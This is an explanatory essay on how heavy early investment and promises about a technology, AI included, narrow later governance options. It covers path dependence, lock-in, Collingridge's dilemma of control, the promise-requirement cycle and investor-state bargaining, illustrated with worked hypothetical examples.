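# How large early investment commitments constrain later governance choices for AI

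## What does it mean for early investment to constrain later governance?

Governments and companies keep making decisions about a technology for decades after the first investment in it. Their governance options, meaning the decisions still open to them, include banning the technology, licensing it, delaying it, requiring safety equipment and settling who pays when it does harm. Research in economics, political science and the study of technology suggests that heavy early spending can make some of these options unavailable. Much of that research grew out of cases such as typewriters, railways and nuclear reactors, and writers on artificial intelligence have since drawn on it. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, count path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones, among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental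 risks. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects both path dependence and organised opposition to shape the spread of AI.

### Money spent, money owed and money expected

A capital commitment is money that someone has already spent on a technology, or has promised by contract, debt or public pledge. For example, a regulator might propose to stop work on a chain of factories when the company building them has already spent $2 billion on the first one, owes another $5 billion to contractors and bondholders, and has told its shareholders that it will build $20 billion worth more.

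The company can recover only the part of the $2 billion that the land and machines would fetch on resale. It owes the $5 billion whether or not the factories open, and if it defaults, its creditors take the loss. Nobody is legally required to spend the $20 billion, but the share price, the suppliers' hiring and the local town's budget may all depend on it. The companies now building AI data centres have made all three kinds of commitment.

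The commitment that is hardest to reverse does not necessarily have the most influence on a political decision. Money that nobody can recover is a sunk cost, and the textbook advice is to ignore it. But a ban can still destroy future income, along with the prospects of everyone counting on it.

Sunk costs can make it cheaper to keep old equipment than to replace it. Suppose an old plant costs $40 a unit to run, while a cleaner replacement would cost $60 a unit including construction. Keeping the old plant is cheaper, even if it cost $90 a unit including its own construction and nobody would build it today. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, the economic historian Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it lasts only as long as the equipment does.

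### Path dependence and lock-in

Railway gauge shows how a choice can outlive the equipment it was made for. The standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and the engineer George Stephenson carried it over to the first modern railways. As Puffert recounts, engineers have mostly favoured something broader, and none of the original equipment is still in use. The gauge survives because new wheels must fit old track, new track must fit old wheels, and each railway gains from matching its neighbours.

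Path dependence is a process in which early events change the cost or likelihood of later choices. Lock-in is its strong form, where leaving the path has become prohibitively costly. The economist Paul David, who made the idea famous with the example of the QWERTY keyboard, named three conditions for it: parts that have to fit together, gains from sharing a common technique, and investment that is hard to reverse. Authors have since used "path dependence" loosely. Page (2006), in an essay also called *Path Dependence*, complained that the term had come to cover almost any process in which someone could find increasing returns.

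Increasing returns means that an option becomes more attractive as more people take it up. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard models. One of them has two technologies, A and B, and the payoff to each new adopter depends on how many people have already adopted that technology:

| Previous adoptions of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
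| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

Adopters arrive one at a time and choose whichever option, A or B, has the higher payoff at that moment. The first adopter chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. A's payoff then rises as more people adopt it, while B's stays at 4 because it has no users. After ninety adoptions, a newcomer can get 19 from A or 4 from B, although B's payoff would have been 31 if the earlier ninety had chosen it.

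A government that preferred B could pay newcomers to make up the difference. Suppose payoffs rise evenly between the columns, so that B pays 4 plus 0.3 for each previous adopter. If the government acts at the start, it has to subsidise twenty adopters before B matches A's opening payoff of 10, at a total cost of about 63 units. If it waits until ninety people have adopted A, it has to subsidise fifty, because B must now match a payoff of 19, and the total cost is about 383 units, roughly six times as much. In this sense, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes an economy as locked into a path that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily change.

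The early lead can come from chance, through the order in which people happen to adopt. In another version of the model, half the adopters lean towards A by 2 units and half towards B by 2, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. Once A is more than twenty adopters ahead, even people who lean towards B choose A. A single large buyer or a state funding programme could presumably create such a lead by itself, and economists have given this kind of account of the light-water reactor in the United States.

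Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), question whether markets get stuck like this, because the outcome depends on what adopters know. If everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, as with a video format, then people who can read the whole table and expect more than thirty users will choose B immediately. If only B's owner can read it, the owner can sell below cost at first and recover the loss later. Lock-in to an inferior technology that somebody could have avoided therefore needs rather special conditions, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that anyone has documented a case. They also dispute David's keyboard example. The experiments behind the rival Dvorak layout turned out to be dubious, and in the ergonomic studies they cite, its advantage was two to six per cent at most.

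This is a good argument about market failure, but it applies less to governance. Liebowitz and Margolis do not count a choice as inefficient if nobody could have known its drawbacks at the time. A regulator who has just learned of a harm still has to deal with it, even if the original choice was sensible. Their remedies also depend on patents, prices and competitors, which politics mostly lacks.

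In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) builds on that last difference. Arthur had identified four sources of increasing returns: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of coordinating with others, and the wish to back the likely winner. Pierson finds all four in laws and public agencies. People train for jobs that a policy creates, build relationships around it, and make plans that assume it will continue. Pierson objects to calling these adaptations sunk costs, because they keep yielding benefits that would be lost if the policy changed.

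Several features of politics make early choices harder to reverse. People who design a better regulator cannot patent it, politicians have short time horizons, and most legislatures' procedures favour the status quo. Those who hold authority can also use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour. The article's evidence supports persistence more than lock-in, however. Of forty large American voluntary associations founded before 1900, ten still enrolled more than one per cent of the population about a century later, which is impressive, but the other thirty did not.

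### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge described a dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a 1980 book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He attributed the slowness to entrenchment, in which other technologies and habits adjust to the new one, so that changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds another cause, the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

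Collingridge's own example was the motor car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his argument that redesigning the car would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. People did know of some harms while the car was still easy to redesign, though not the ones that later mattered most. In July 1908, Harold Cox, a member of the House of Commons, asked for a ban on any car capable of more than fifteen miles an hour, because fast cars threw up dust and broke the road surface. The minister, John Burns, agreed that speed was one of the causes (Hansard, 1908).

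Some technologies are much harder to correct than others. In his 1983 book on nuclear power Collingridge picked out four traits that make a technology inflexible:

- High capital cost, which means that abandoning the technology writes off a great deal of money.
- Long lead time, the gap between a decision and a working plant. Mistakes come to light late, often when more plants are already under construction.
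- Large unit size, so that there are few units to learn from and each error is a big one.
- Dependence on special infrastructure, such as uranium enrichment, which has little use if the technology goes.

Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge applied a similar list to system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He advised preferring options with a low control cost, meaning the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he favoured technologies with low fixed costs, and systems made of many small units over a few large ones. *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000), which deals with nuclear technology, draws a similar lesson about keeping infrastructure reversible.

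Croy objects that flexibility also costs money. If prediction is impossible at the start, nobody can say how much flexibility is worth paying for, and a developer can't act on Collingridge's advice. Croy thinks that foresight comes in degrees: people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than anyone could forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma less severe but doesn't remove it. Partial foresight justifies some early precaution, and how much depends on how large and irreversible the commitment is.

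### Four meanings of "constrain"

Croy also argues that every decision closes some options and opens others, so there is no sense in counting how many remain. Anyone who claims that a decision constrained later choices therefore has to name the option that somebody lost or found harder to use.

A government might consider banning an industrial process within two years, after companies have already built half the plants they planned. The investment may remove the option altogether, because the country cannot do without the output or because a binding agreement forbids the ban. It may leave the ban possible but more expensive or disruptive, because the government would have to pay compensation or put up with shortages. It may delay the ban by fifteen years, until the plants are due to close anyway. Or it may reshape the ban into a filter requirement for new plants only.

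Removing an option corresponds to lock-in and is probably rare. Collingridge's phrase "costly and slow" covers making an option more expensive and delaying it. Reshaping an option is the easiest effect to miss, because the government still passes a law and can point to it. One decision can show several of these effects, as when a ministry pays compensation and also grants a long transition.

Early investment can also have the opposite effect. Pierson points out that an early step sometimes matters because it provokes a reaction against it. A building boom may create opposition that leads to stricter rules.

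### The counterfactual test

Early investment constrained a decision only if the decision would have been different with less money at stake. This counterfactual test is hard to apply.

If a legislature with a large domestic industry rejects a strict safety law, the investment may be the reason. But legislators may also fear that a rival country will pull ahead, and they might fear it just as much if the industry were half the size. Genus and Stirling record that Collingridge treated competition between firms or states, and the dogmatism of experts, as obstacles separate from entrenchment. Rivalry can even explain the investment. A government that wants a technology for military or prestige reasons may fund it and then regulate it gently, in which case the funding and the leniency have a common cause. These explanations are hard to separate for nuclear power, because the size and central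 control that made it inflexible were part of its appeal to states.

Ideology raises a similar difficulty, because a government that dislikes regulation will turn down the safety law however much anyone has invested. Lobbying is harder to classify. When companies lobby to protect plants they have already paid for, lobbying is how the investment affects the decision, so it counts as part of the investment's effect. But firms with few assets also lobby, and sometimes win through good connections or a better argument. Causation may also run the other way, if investors put their money where they already expect light rules.

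Early investment may also constrain governance by keeping some rules from being proposed at all. Pierson draws on an older debate about power in which one side held that the most unequal power is seldom visible, because the weaker party anticipates the reaction and never raises the matter. An official who expects an industry to defeat a rule may not draft it, which leaves no vote or memo for a historian to find. Critics replied that nobody could test such claims systematically. They had a point, because if silence counts as proof of constraint, no evidence could count against it.

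The most useful evidence comes from comparisons where the amount invested differs but little else does. For example, two states in one country face the same foreign rivals but may have very different amounts invested. A single regulator may have ruled on similar questions before and after a building boom. Laws that treat existing plants more leniently than new ones offer the best comparison, because rivalry and ideology apply equally to both. Even then, money may not fully explain the difference, because fitting new equipment to an old plant can be technically harder than designing it in from the start.

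## How do promises about a technology turn into commitments?

People usually invest in a new technology before anyone knows how well it will work. They rely on promissory expectations, which are public claims about what the technology will deliver, made to attract money, allies or permission. Since the early 1990s, sociologists have argued that these promises can end up obliging people to act, even though they are easy to make and create no debt. Their field, the sociology of expectations, gives a detailed account of how capital commitments begin.

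Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the approach as looking at the future instead of into it. They study how people use forecasts now to raise funds, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, leaving aside whether the forecasts are correct. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, helped to develop the field's central idea that expectations are performative, meaning that they can help bring about what they predict. For example, a forecast that a technology will soon be everywhere can attract the engineers and investors who make it widespread. Nerlich (2017) explains that when people portray a future, they prompt actions, such as investments, that bring it about.

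A believable promise can also give a technology the kind of early lead that Arthur modelled, before it has any users at all.

### From promise to requirement

In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) studied expectations at three levels: a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the growth of a field around membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations shaped the project's research agenda and protected it. Van Lente's central claim is that promises turn into requirements at all three levels and that the levels are connected. Later writers call this process the promise-requirement cycle.

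In a hypothetical case, a company tells a health ministry that its AI system will do the first reading of all routine hospital scans within five years. The country is short of radiologists, so the ministry has a reason to listen. People accept the promise once they start to plan around it. The ministry writes it into a ten-year plan, a university hospital offers to take part, and investors value the company as if it already had a national contract.

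The promise then becomes a requirement. "All routine scans" is too vague to check, so the ministry sets a target of 60 per cent by the third year. The company can hardly object to a goal it proposed. The ministry has taken on an obligation too, because patients can now ask why waiting times have not fallen.

The requirement justifies funds and a protected space, where the project is exempt from some of the tests other work must pass. The ministry grants $200 million, opens patient records at five hospitals and waives part of the usual approval procedure for the pilot. Poor early results count as normal early problems. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) describes this protection as temporary. The project eventually needs a concrete result, though the result can fall far short of the promise if it persuades funders to pay for another round.

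In the fourth year the system reads only 20 per cent of scans. Stopping would look like failure, because the minister would have to explain the $200 million. The ministry has also cut training places for radiologists by a third. The cycle starts again when the company makes a narrower promise, to sort urgent scans from routine ones, and the ministry pays for that.

The ministry stays on this path because it is short of radiologists and because changing course would embarrass the current minister. The shortage is entrenchment of the kind Collingridge described. Any government would face it, and training the missing staff will take years. The embarrassment may disappear at the next election, since a new government can quickly disown its predecessor's promises.

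### Allies and opponents

Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, applies these ideas to fields such as biotechnology and nanotechnology, whose promoters have to convince the wider public as well as their funders. Such a promise needs legitimacy, which comes from linking the technology to a problem people already consider urgent. It also needs credibility, which depends on the promoter's record and allies, and particularly on support from leading specialists. Promoters can gain credibility by presenting technical progress as a law of nature. For example, Moore's law describes engineers' record of doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but calling it a law suggests that the future it predicts is inevitable.

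Promises also tie people together by giving them roles. Saying "you have a problem and I have the solution" gives each party a role. In the hospital example, the company becomes the supplier everyone must deal with, the hospitals become test sites, and the patients become future beneficiaries. Each party makes arrangements that work only if the others stay in their roles, so leaving becomes harder for all of them.

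Joly describes a sequence in which several options narrow to one promise, the promise turns into requirements, and the technology finally seems necessary. Joly and Le Renard (2021) still describe promises as making a new technology appear necessary. Joly's main example is agricultural research, where work on genetically modified crops locked out ecological farming methods that might have brought wide benefits. In Joly's view, nobody can be sure that the chosen path is more efficient or fruitful than the neglected ones. The sequence can break down, however, because farmers, consumers and genes do not always behave as the promoter's plan assumes.

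One reason promises can fail to turn into commitments is that big promises provoke opposition. Joly suggests that the wider the claims for a technology, the stronger the counter-claims. When promoters offered genetically modified crops as the answer to world hunger, critics replied that hunger has social and political causes, and that small farmers could not afford the seed. Nanotechnology's promoters ended up arguing about "grey goo", the fear that tiny self-copying machines would consume everything. Joly supports this relationship with examples but no measurements. If it holds, it qualifies the idea that promises narrow governance options, because an extravagant promise may lead to stricter rules than a modest one would have. The dispute can also draw attention away from more mundane questions that a regulator could settle.

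### How a promise reaches policy

Konrad and Böhle write in *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes* that shared expectations influence which developments seem relevant, urgent, possible or inevitable. These expectations can affect the agenda before anyone proposes a rule. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s it seemed close, and one British company expected to be running clinical trials in 1996. A government regulator told Brown and Michael that the official committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone had been thinking about whole organs. Yet other researchers were interested in using animal cells to treat the brain. The early promise had therefore helped to determine which expertise was available to the regulator.

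A promise can also make regulation look harmful to the people the technology is supposed to help. Joly quotes an American under-secretary of commerce who said in 2004 that nanotechnology might feed the hungry, cure diseases and let the blind see, and that trying to halt it would therefore be "unethical". In France, supporters of genetically modified maize accused its opponents of keeping a treatment from children with cystic fibrosis. It later emerged that there were other ways to make the medicine.

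The arithmetic behind this framing can mislead. Suppose the scan-reading company has promised to catch 2,000 extra cancers a year, and the ministry is considering a one-year safety trial before more hospitals use the system. The trial seems to deny 2,000 patients an early diagnosis. But if there is only a one in five chance that the system works as promised, and otherwise it does no better than doctors, the expected loss is 400 early diagnoses. The ministry would also learn from the trial whether the system works as promised. The harms that the trial might prevent have no comparable figure, because the company's promise covered only benefits.

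Officials who believe a technology is inevitable will ask how to adapt to it and may never ask whether to allow it. Joly notes that European promoters have often relied on the fear of lagging behind other regions. Promoters can make rivalry between countries part of the promise, which complicates the counterfactual test because that test treats rivalry as a separate explanation for lenient rules.

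Joly observes that promoters describe a technology as radically new when they address investors and patent offices, but as nothing unusual when people worry about its risks. A regulator who accepts the second description has little reason to write new rules.

Governments sometimes make the promises themselves. Konrad and Böhle summarise research by Hielscher and Kivimaa on smart meters in Britain, where policymakers used expectations to justify the programme and then maintained those expectations by linking them to one energy goal after another. Joly warns that officials who both promote a technology and guard the public interest end up with confused responsibilities. But a shared vision can still leave much room for disagreement. Karhunmaa's study of Finland, in the same collection, found that national and city governments both wanted carbon neutrality, but national policymakers favoured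 stable, predictable policies while the cities favoured flexible ones.

### What studies of AI have found

Much of the evidence on AI promises comes from public documents. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) examined AI policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, reports that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, although their plans diverged in politics, economics and culture. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions create a lock-in, because investments must earn returns and promises must be fulfilled. This is van Lente's cycle on the scale of a state. But a strategy paper can't show whether a government tried to change course, or what it would have lost by doing so.

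Other evidence suggests that the argument was still open when lawmakers were drafting binding rules. Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act. Respondents disagreed with one another about what AI is and how far the law should guide it, and they also disagreed with the lawmakers.

In 2025, Oldenburg and Papyshev examined how stories about AI risk constrain governments. They chose one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could exterminate humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed technology up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harms to marginalised people. They compared the texts' visions of the future, social values, views of science and assumptions about how much control people have. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three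 camps treat AI's path as predetermined, which narrows the policies that governments consider viable.

I am not sure their own findings support this.

MIRI calls for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, and DAIR says that communities may refuse a harmful system. Both positions assume that people can change AI's path. The three texts also contain no government decisions, so the paper offers a hypothesis about constraint but does not test it.

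*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, draws on documents from earlier periods of AI enthusiasm and interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain. The interviews date from 2017 to 2019, an uncertain period before new long-term investment in 2020 and 2021. The specialists said that hype could damage their research by making people expect or fear too much, but many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds. Some tailored their proposals to whatever the government's funding strategy favoured, which is roughly what van Lente's theory predicts.

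Chance also played a part. Galanos describes how a British list of seven "great technologies" became a list of eight after an encounter on a train with the politician David Willetts. The thesis is good evidence that expectations steer research money, but it contains much less about rules because Galanos left regulation for later work.

### Broken promises and useful warnings

Funders have abandoned AI before. Historians of the field usually count two "AI winters", one in the mid-1970s and one in the early 1990s, when investors lost trust in researchers who had promised too much. These slumps suggest that funders can still withdraw after accepting a promise. Audétat thinks that ventures probably fade away much more often than they reach the market, and that usually nobody answers for the broken promises.

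Galanos doubts that "winter" is the right word for AI's slumps. Researchers continued their work under other names, and enthusiasm moved from one social group to another. Supporters of the perceptron, an early kind of neural network, waited from the 1960s until the 2010s for their approach to win general recognition. So funders could withdraw their money even though the expertise survived. The slumps also mostly involved research funding, which a government can cut at its next budget, so they are a weaker guide to what happens once a promise has led to large buildings and long-term debt.

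Van Lente's cycle can also fail when a technology delivers results. Audétat points to some that lost their funding because they did not attract venture capital or because they threatened established interests. Others kept their funding without delivering, as if their backers could postpone the requirement forever. We cannot predict from the cycle alone which of these will happen. Audétat argues that the outcome also depends on finance and popularity, and that alarm can make a technology popular as easily as enthusiasm can.

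A frightening story can attract resources. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in the early 1930s, and according to Audétat, it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that others must build the bomb before Nazi Germany did. Warnings about AI have also attracted money. Galanos notes that several institutes for studying existential risk have appeared. A prediction that attracted investment may have either weakened or strengthened the case for control.

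Memories of past disappointment offer only limited protection against inflated hopes for the next technology. Brown and Michael's interviewees agreed that people had expected too much of xenotransplantation, but they disagreed about stem cells, which had become the next source of hope. A kidney surgeon thought stem cells would not meet the same obstacles, while a laboratory researcher expected them to hit the same "brick walls". Brown and Michael connect this to the "certainty trough", the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that people who use knowledge without producing it tend to be the most confident in it. Those who produce the knowledge see its weaknesses, and outsiders distrust it for reasons of their own. Ministers and investors are presumably often users of this kind.

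Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit from a rising share price long before anyone checks the promise, while investors, patients and policymakers usually bear the consequences when it fails.

### When does a promise bind?

A promise merely accompanies a decision if the government would have made the same decision without it. In the scan-reading example, the ministry might have wanted to support a national AI company all along, and shorter waiting times may just have been the most presentable reason.

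The best time to check whether a promise about a technology has become a commitment is when the promise starts to fail. If a ministry then stops funding the technology, the promise had persuaded it without binding it. If the ministry keeps funding it for a new reason, the original promise may never have mattered much. Something like this seems to have happened with personalised medicine in Finland, which Tarkkala and colleagues followed from 2005 to 2015. Konrad and Böhle report that the label survived while its content shifted from better health services towards economic prospects.

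The clearest sign that a promise has become binding would be officials who no longer believe it and would prefer to stop, but continue because of what they have already said or arranged. From outside, they would look just like officials who had found a new reason to continue. Researchers would need internal papers or candid interviews to tell the two groups apart, and manifestos and published strategies would be of little use.

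Even then, the effects of the pledge and the money may be hard to separate. It would help to compare two regions that heard the same promise, where only one had responded by cutting training places for radiologists and now had too few of them. If both regions resisted a stricter approval rule, the promise or national politics would more likely explain it. If only the region with the shortage resisted, the cause would more probably be the cuts it had made.

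## Does sunk capital weaken the regulator or the investor?

Once a company has put its money into a plant, either the company or the government could gain bargaining power. Many political scientists have argued that large investments restrain governments, which become reluctant to damage something their economies rely on. Economists and scholars of international business have argued almost the reverse, that the investor has to give in because, for example, a company cannot move a copper mine when the government raises taxes. Real cases support both theories, and a hypothetical factory can show how both can be right.

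### One plant, before and after construction

Suppose a plant costs $100 million to build, then earns $150 million and costs $30 million to run over its life. It has no resale value and, for simplicity, the investors don't mind when the money arrives.

| | Before construction | After construction |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue still to come | 150 | 150 |
| Running costs still to pay | 30 | 30 |
| Building costs still to pay | 100 | 0 |
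| Most that a new rule can cost before the firm gives up | 20 | 120 |

Suppose a firm can spend 100 to build a plant that will earn 120 after operating costs. Before construction, a rule that costs the firm more than 20 stops the project. After construction, the firm can't recover the 100, so it keeps the plant running under any rule that costs up to 120.

Now suppose that smoke from the plant does 80 of damage to the neighbours, and the government orders the firm to fit a filter that costs 60 and removes all the smoke. The plant stays open because it still brings in 60 more than it costs to run. But the investors paid 100, so they have lost 40, and nobody will build another plant on the same terms.

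The government could therefore impose the filter without losing the plant, but only because the firm had already spent its money. That same spending makes a ban harder to justify. If no filter existed, the government would have to choose between the plant and clean air. A government that counted everyone's gains and losses equally would refuse permission at the planning stage, because the plant would be worth 20 to its owners and do 80 of damage. Once the plant was built, the same government would let it run, because closing it would give up 120 of future income to prevent 80 of damage.

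### Five ways capital can hold a government back

The 120 of future income is a good reason for caution, but officials may also worry about wasting the 100 that nobody can recover. Suppose instead that the firm has spent only 60 on construction and has 40 still to spend when a rule costing 90 arrives. Spending the remaining 40 would now bring in only 30 (120 minus 90), so it makes sense to stop. A minister who backed the project may still press for an exemption, because voters would see the unfinished plant.

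Investors can also appeal to the law. A firm that invested on the strength of the old rules may have a reliance interest, meaning a claim to protection when those rules change. Legislators can grandfather the firm's existing plant, which exempts it from the new rule, or pay compensation. Similar reasoning underlies limits on requiring changes to existing nuclear reactors and the claims that foreign investors bring against states under treaties.

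The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of how governments depend on business for growth, jobs and tax in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets*. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* (2016), the book traced the power of business partly to its structural position in the economy, and much of the recent research starts from it. Firms decide how much to invest, and a government in a market economy can't order them to invest more. If they hold back, people lose their jobs, tax revenue falls, and voters blame the government. Ministers therefore have a reason to keep investors content even when no company has asked them for anything.

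Lindblom later called the market a prison. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, summarises his argument that many reforms automatically bring punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy, so the market represses change without stopping it completely. For example, if a government doubles the minimum wage overnight, each employer can decide to hire fewer people without conspiring with the others.

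In 1988 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used a formal model to examine this dependence and found it weaker than it looked. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of income between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment. The design of the tax matters a great deal. A 50 per cent tax on the plant's income after running costs takes 60, so the firm never builds. If the firm can first deduct the cost of construction, the same rate takes only 10, and the firm builds.

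But Przeworski and Wallerstein also found that such policies can reduce investment when they are expected but not yet in force. Suppose the new tax starts next year, with a deduction only for plants built after that date. A plant built this year would pay the full 60, so firms wait. A reforming government may therefore face a slump before it sees any benefits, which is a problem if an election falls in between.

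Politicians have made the growth argument about AI. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* records that in 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. They worried about its effect on the state's "innovation economy", and Newsom vetoed the bill. The letter is evidence that the legislators thought the argument was acceptable to make publicly, but not of how much it influenced the veto.

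Owners and workers can also organise. If the numbers are in millions of dollars, the filter costs the firm $60 million and saves its neighbours $80 million. Spread over a million neighbours, the saving is $80 each, which is hardly worth a day at a public hearing, while the firm can afford lawyers. Its workers have less reason to object to the filter, because the plant stays open, but they would probably join the owners in fighting a ban.

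This kind of pressure is hard to measure. The number of firms lobbying the American government on AI-related issues nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, according to *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. But the count combines lobbying on science and technology, computing, and manufacturing, and it includes a firm more than once if the firm lobbied on several of these. Much of the increase may have little to do with AI.

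Finally, losses can spread through the financial system. If the firm borrowed to build its plant, banks and pension funds may lose money and then have less to lend to others. A box in *AI's Political Impact* compares the AI boom with American railways in the nineteenth century and telecommunications in the late 1990s. Telecommunications companies had debts of about $1 trillion when their boom ended, and 23 of them went bankrupt. They had built far ahead of demand, and in 2002 customers were using only 2.7 per cent of the fibre-optic lines. The box is about overinvestment and debt, and regulators did not cause that crash, but a regulator who expects a strict rule to set off similar losses has a reason to hesitate.

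Of these five channels, the dependence on growth has the least to do with sunk money. Lindblom's firms get their power from money they have not yet invested. The company in the earlier example would get most of this power from the $20 billion it had not yet spent. The $5 billion it owed could frighten a government that worries about the banks. The $2 billion it had already spent on its first factory may give it no power, because it can't withdraw that money.

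### The investor as hostage

Raymond Vernon, a scholar of multinational companies, built his theory of the "obsolescing bargain" on that last point in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which dealt with companies that extracted oil and minerals in developing countries. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains the sequence. At first the company can choose between several countries, or has skills that the host country lacks, so the government offers it favourable terms. Then the company sinks its money into a mine that it cannot move. Local people learn the business, local competitors appear, and the mine may turn out to be more profitable than anyone expected, with the profits going abroad. The government comes to resent the original deal, and because it now needs the company less, it raises taxes, adds conditions or takes the mine.

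In economics, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It calls a policy consistent if, in every period, the government chooses what is best for the current situation, taking what people have already done as given. A government that chooses this way overlooks how its policies affect investment beforehand, because people invest partly on the basis of the policies they expect.

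In the simplest version, firms invest in one period and the government sets a rule in the next. The government weighs the rule's costs and benefits with the investment already in place, whereas an ideal plan would also count how the prospect of the rule had changed the investment. Kydland and Prescott show that the two approaches lead to the same rule only if expected rules have no effect on investment, or if changes in investment have no effect on welfare. The gap between them is the time-inconsistency problem, and it appears even when everyone shares the same aims and the government knows exactly what its actions will do.

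Suppose our plant produces no smoke, and the government simply wants 60 in tax. Once the plant is built, the firm will pay the tax and stay open. But a firm that expects the tax won't build, so the government collects nothing and the country goes without a plant that would have been worth 20 more than it cost. Promising not to levy the tax doesn't help if everyone can see that the government will want to break the promise.

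Kydland and Prescott use patents to illustrate the problem. Once an inventor has made a useful discovery, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it. But few people would pay for research if governments allowed this, so governments promise patent protection in advance and are expected to honour it.

In their other example, investing first gives people leverage over the government, whereas it leaves the inventor at the government's mercy. Suppose it would be best if nobody lived on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, it is worth building dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government then has to pay for the levees.

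The difference lies in who gains when the government breaks a promise. Cancelling a patent gives the public cheaper goods at the inventor's expense. Refusing to build a levee saves the government some money, but many of its own citizens' houses flood, and their losses count against refusing. Kydland and Prescott specify that a person expects protection if "he and others" build on a flood plain, and a government presumably wouldn't dam a river to protect a single house.

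### What happened to real bargains?

Vernon's theory seemed to fit the early 1970s, when many developing countries nationalised foreign mines and oil fields, but its later record is much weaker. Eden and colleagues report a widespread view in their field that bargains have seldom obsolesced, and that governments have moved from "red tape" to "red carpet" treatment of foreign companies. Cities now compete to attract these companies. Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that manufacturers, particularly in high-technology industries, mostly kept their bargaining power after they had invested.

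Kobrin measured success by the share of the local business that the foreign company owned. This is a reasonable measure for a study of nationalisation, but we can learn little from it about safety rules, because a company can keep all its shares and still have to install an expensive filter.

Lindblom's theory has the opposite problem. If states depend so heavily on capital, business should rarely lose a political fight. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, notes that earlier scholars struggled to explain why it loses so often. One possible explanation, illustrated by the plant, is that a firm with sunk capital can lose badly without leaving, so the government never suffers the punishment Lindblom described.

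The two theories can also lead to different readings of the same factory. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* uses Tesla's plant in Brandenburg, Germany, to illustrate the privileged position of business under a social democratic government. But the plant had already opened, and Vernon would have expected Tesla's bargaining power to fall at that point. To decide between the theories, we would need to know whether the state's politicians were thinking about the existing factory or about further investment they hoped to get.

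### When does sunk money bind a government?

The plant's investors were helpless because the government wanted nothing more from them, shared none of their losses and owed them no compensation. Changing any one of these conditions gives the investors some protection.

**The government wants more investment.** Suppose every plant brings the public 100 in wages and cheaper goods, and the government ignores profits because the shareholders live abroad. An unfiltered plant also does 80 in smoke damage, so its net benefit to the public is 20. Ordering a filter for the first plant gains the public 80 but deters later plants worth 20 each. The government therefore orders the filter if it expects three more plants, but not if it expects five.

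Investors have little reason to believe a government that says the filter is a special case and that later plants will be exempt, because it will face the same temptation once the next plant is built. A rule that costs 60 wipes out the expected profit of 20 even if the chance that the government will impose it is only slightly above one in three.

The government could solve this by paying 40 towards the filter on each new plant. The firm would then break even, and the public would gain 60 instead of 20. A government that wants more investment can therefore still choose clean air, but taxpayers would cover part of the cost, and a government without spare money may not be able to pay.

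Canada's National Energy Program seems to have failed for similar reasons. In a 1986 study cited by Eden and colleagues, Barbara Jenkins found that multinational oil companies defeated it by cancelling new investments, moving their rigs out of the country and winning the American government's support. They could not remove the wells they had already drilled, so their leverage came from movable rigs, unspent money and a powerful ally. It is hard to tell how much each contributed.

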